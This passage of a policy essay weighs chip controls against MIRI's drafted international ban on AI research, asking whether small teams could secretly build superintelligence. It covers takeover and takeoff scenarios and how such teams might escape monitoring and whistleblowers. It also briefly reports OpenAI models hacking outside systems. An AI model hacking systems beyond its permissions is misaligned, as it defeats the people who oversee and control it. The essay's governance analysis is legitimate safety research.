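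Safe Superintelligence, for example, could easily exceed the EU threshold and would struggle to hide its chips, but it is not one of the six companies in the Accord. None of these controls would normally detect three researchers testing a new learning rule on a few chips.

### If tens of thousands of groups could do it

Byrnes expects that sort of work to lead to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that once someone has discovered and developed the new kind of AI, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks governments would gain little from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run.

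His prediction follows from his belief that about ten H100s would be enough. Ten of them cost around $300,000 in 2025, and a team could rent them for much less. If 20,000 groups had the method, each would need a yearly chance of causing a disaster below about one in 400,000 to keep the combined yearly chance under 5%. No regulator could expect 20,000 groups to meet that standard, and it wouldn't know about many of them.

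But there would be so many builders only if the method were cheap from the start and became public. If Greenblatt is right that developers would first use the new method in training runs of around 10^26 FLOP, few groups could afford those runs, and governments could find most of them by tracking chips. Governments would then have some time to act before the cost fell.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against AI are helping the wrong people. He thinks progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results. Most campaigns criticise LLMs, so a researcher who wants to replace LLMs with something more powerful can agree with the campaigners and present the replacement as the safe alternative. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability",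 "robustness" and "interpretability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to persuade colleagues and regulators too.

This danger is plausible, but his examples are about how researchers describe their work. They don't show that campaigns have brought these researchers money or protected them from regulation. Campaigners could also avoid the problem by opposing every kind of superintelligence, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) already does.

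### A ban on some research

If controls on chips can't stop a method that needs little computing power, the obvious remedy is to stop people from discovering it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a full international agreement that attempts this. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

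Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that sets limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Officials must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP under favourable conditions, and two years to reach 10^24.

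These limits would stop every leading LLM developer from training a new frontier model, but they might not affect Byrnes's small team. The team's ten H100s would be below the limit on chips. If the team finished training in two weeks, as Byrnes expects, it would use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount that needs approval.

Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow it to be trained outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The ban could extend beyond neural networks, and the notes on the draft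 mention brain-inspired AI as one possibility.

They give three reasons for it. First, the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold every year, so a fixed limit allows more and more capable systems. After five years at that rate, officials would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to keep the same abilities out of reach. At 16× a year, the low end of MIRI's later estimate for models that catch up with earlier ones, they would have to make the same cut within two years. Second, a single discovery, like the Transformer, can bring years of progress at once and with little warning. Third, a different kind of AI would probably need far less compute, so the agreement "would not be robust" to its success.

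### Checking that nobody breaks the ban

Governments would enforce the research ban mainly by watching people. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now, and place auditors inside some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. If the United States, China and any other members of the governing council agreed that a site was suspicious, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

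Watching the people who build today's leading models looks feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, only hundreds of whom are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and interviewing each of them for one day a year would take about 300 officials. But millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing ten million people this way would take more than 40,000 officials, and most of the interviews would be a waste of time.

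Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a small project. If each member independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, then by the earlier formula a project of a thousand people would almost certainly be reported within a year. A team of twenty would have an 82% chance of going unreported that year, and a team of three would have a 97% chance. Close colleagues who believe in the project may be even less likely to report it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

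They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would greatly reduce the number of people who try. That seems right, but the value of a ban depends on whether anyone has already discovered the method. Before then, a ban could delay the discovery by years, because even a secretive team learns from what others publish. Afterwards, near-complete obedience would not be enough. If 20,000 groups had the method and the ban stopped 99% of them, 200 would remain. If each of those had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 87%.

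Byrnes thinks regulation of toy-model research is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if such regulation were a good idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the agreement they propose, and suggest introducing it in stages.

### Objections from free inquiry

A ban on teaching and publishing ideas is a serious restriction, and Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. It is unsettled whether such secrecy is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

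Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons also depended less on secrecy, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. A team with Byrnes's algorithm would need chips that many laboratories already own, so keeping the algorithm secret would be nearly the only protection.

The boundaries would also be hard to draw. If the cortex runs the learning algorithm that Byrnes describes, a neuroscientist studying memory loss might discover part of it by accident. The draft provides for secure reporting of accidental discoveries, but the scientist would have to recognise what she had found. A government could also use the agreement's powers to watch scientists it disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built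 an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

That answer is convincing if superintelligence is close and a ban would prevent it, but less so if small groups can evade the ban, because the public would then suffer the harms of surveillance and might still face superintelligence.

### Would limits on compute be enough?

For LLMs, a ban on research may be less necessary than Scher and colleagues suppose. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* builds on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured progress came from improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. If developers couldn't make their runs larger, they would gain much less from these improvements and would find it harder to notice new ones.

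Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the period from 2017 to 2025:

| | Gain in efficiency | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grew as it actually did | 21,400× | about 7 months |
| Compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 155× | about 13 months |

Nearly all of the 155× gain came from switching to the Transformer, and without that change progress at a fixed scale would have been far slower. A cap on compute would therefore also slow the improvement of algorithms, so it would stay effective for longer than the threefold yearly fall suggests.

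The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while trying to hold back research. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, which proposes increasing the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly made one would be easy to notice at today's scale, because it might still be a hundred times as efficient as the older networks. Larger runs would make other undiscovered improvements just as easy to notice.

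The evidence is mostly about how well models predict text. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but has found no conclusive measurements. Its calculation also fixes compute at a millionth of the cap in MIRI's draft, and progress at 10^24 FLOP might be faster.

More importantly for small teams, Forethought's analysis is about LLMs. It weakens the case for banning research that makes LLMs more efficient, but not the case for banning research into a cheap replacement for them. Officials would also find research into a replacement the hardest to detect.

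### Would a small team be safer?

If governments can't stop every small team, it matters whether such a team would be more careful than a large company. A small team has some advantages. Twenty people can agree on a goal and keep to it more easily than thousands can, and if they become alarmed, they can stop without convincing shareholders or customers. They can also keep a dangerous method from spreading, which is important if thousands of others could use it. Safe Superintelligence was founded partly on this reasoning, and its founders said that having no products to sell would protect its safety work from commercial pressure.

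But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the team's mistakes. If the team has invented a new kind of AI, hardly anyone else will know enough to review it, and explaining it to an auditor risks leaks. Safety work would also take up a larger share of a small staff. A fifty-person laboratory that put five people on the sort of internal team the Accord requires would lose a tenth of its researchers and engineers. A team of ten might have nobody whose main task was to look for dangers.

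Large companies don't always listen to staff who raise safety concerns. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Still, someone at OpenAI gave those warnings, and the public eventually heard about them. A small group of friends who have staked their careers on one idea may have nobody inclined to object.

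A large company also learns from its customers, who find faults in each model before the company builds a stronger one. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent before anyone deploys it, even inside the laboratory that made it. If he is right, a small team will have no experience with a slightly weaker version in ordinary use. A large laboratory would have the same problem, but it would have more people to test the system in the short time available.

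### The plan to build a safe AI first

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped to solve the problem by being that small team. Their institute, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to work out how to make a "Friendly AI", one whose goals would be reliably good for people, and to build it before anyone else built a dangerous one. The plan followed from their view of takeoff, in which the first superintelligence could prevent all later ones. The world would then need only one group to get it right, and a few exceptionally careful people might be the best choice. For the same reason, the institute intended to keep its most important insights private.

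Hanson objected to the idea of a contest with a single winner. In 2008 he warned that people who see a new technology as a total war are likely to bring one about, because each side then has a reason to strike first and refuse to share. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that it would be extremely dangerous to give an AI great power based on a theory, however carefully checked, because its designers could easily have made a mistake that only experience would reveal. He preferred AI that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. He also saw little in the institute's record to suggest it could succeed at something so difficult.

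The plan also required the careful team to finish before careless ones, even though that team had to solve the safety problem in addition to the technical problem they all faced. It could finish first only if it had a large lead or the others were far from succeeding.

The institute, now MIRI, has since given up the plan. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Byrnes also hopes that the simple core stays undiscovered until people have a much better plan for making it safe. He doesn't expect governments to arrange that delay, so he wants researchers to work out how to control brain-like AGI well before it exists. A small team that made the discovery could then use the researchers' methods, much as it would use other people's chips and data. If the methods weren't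 ready, the team might have two years or less to invent them, going by Byrnes's estimate.
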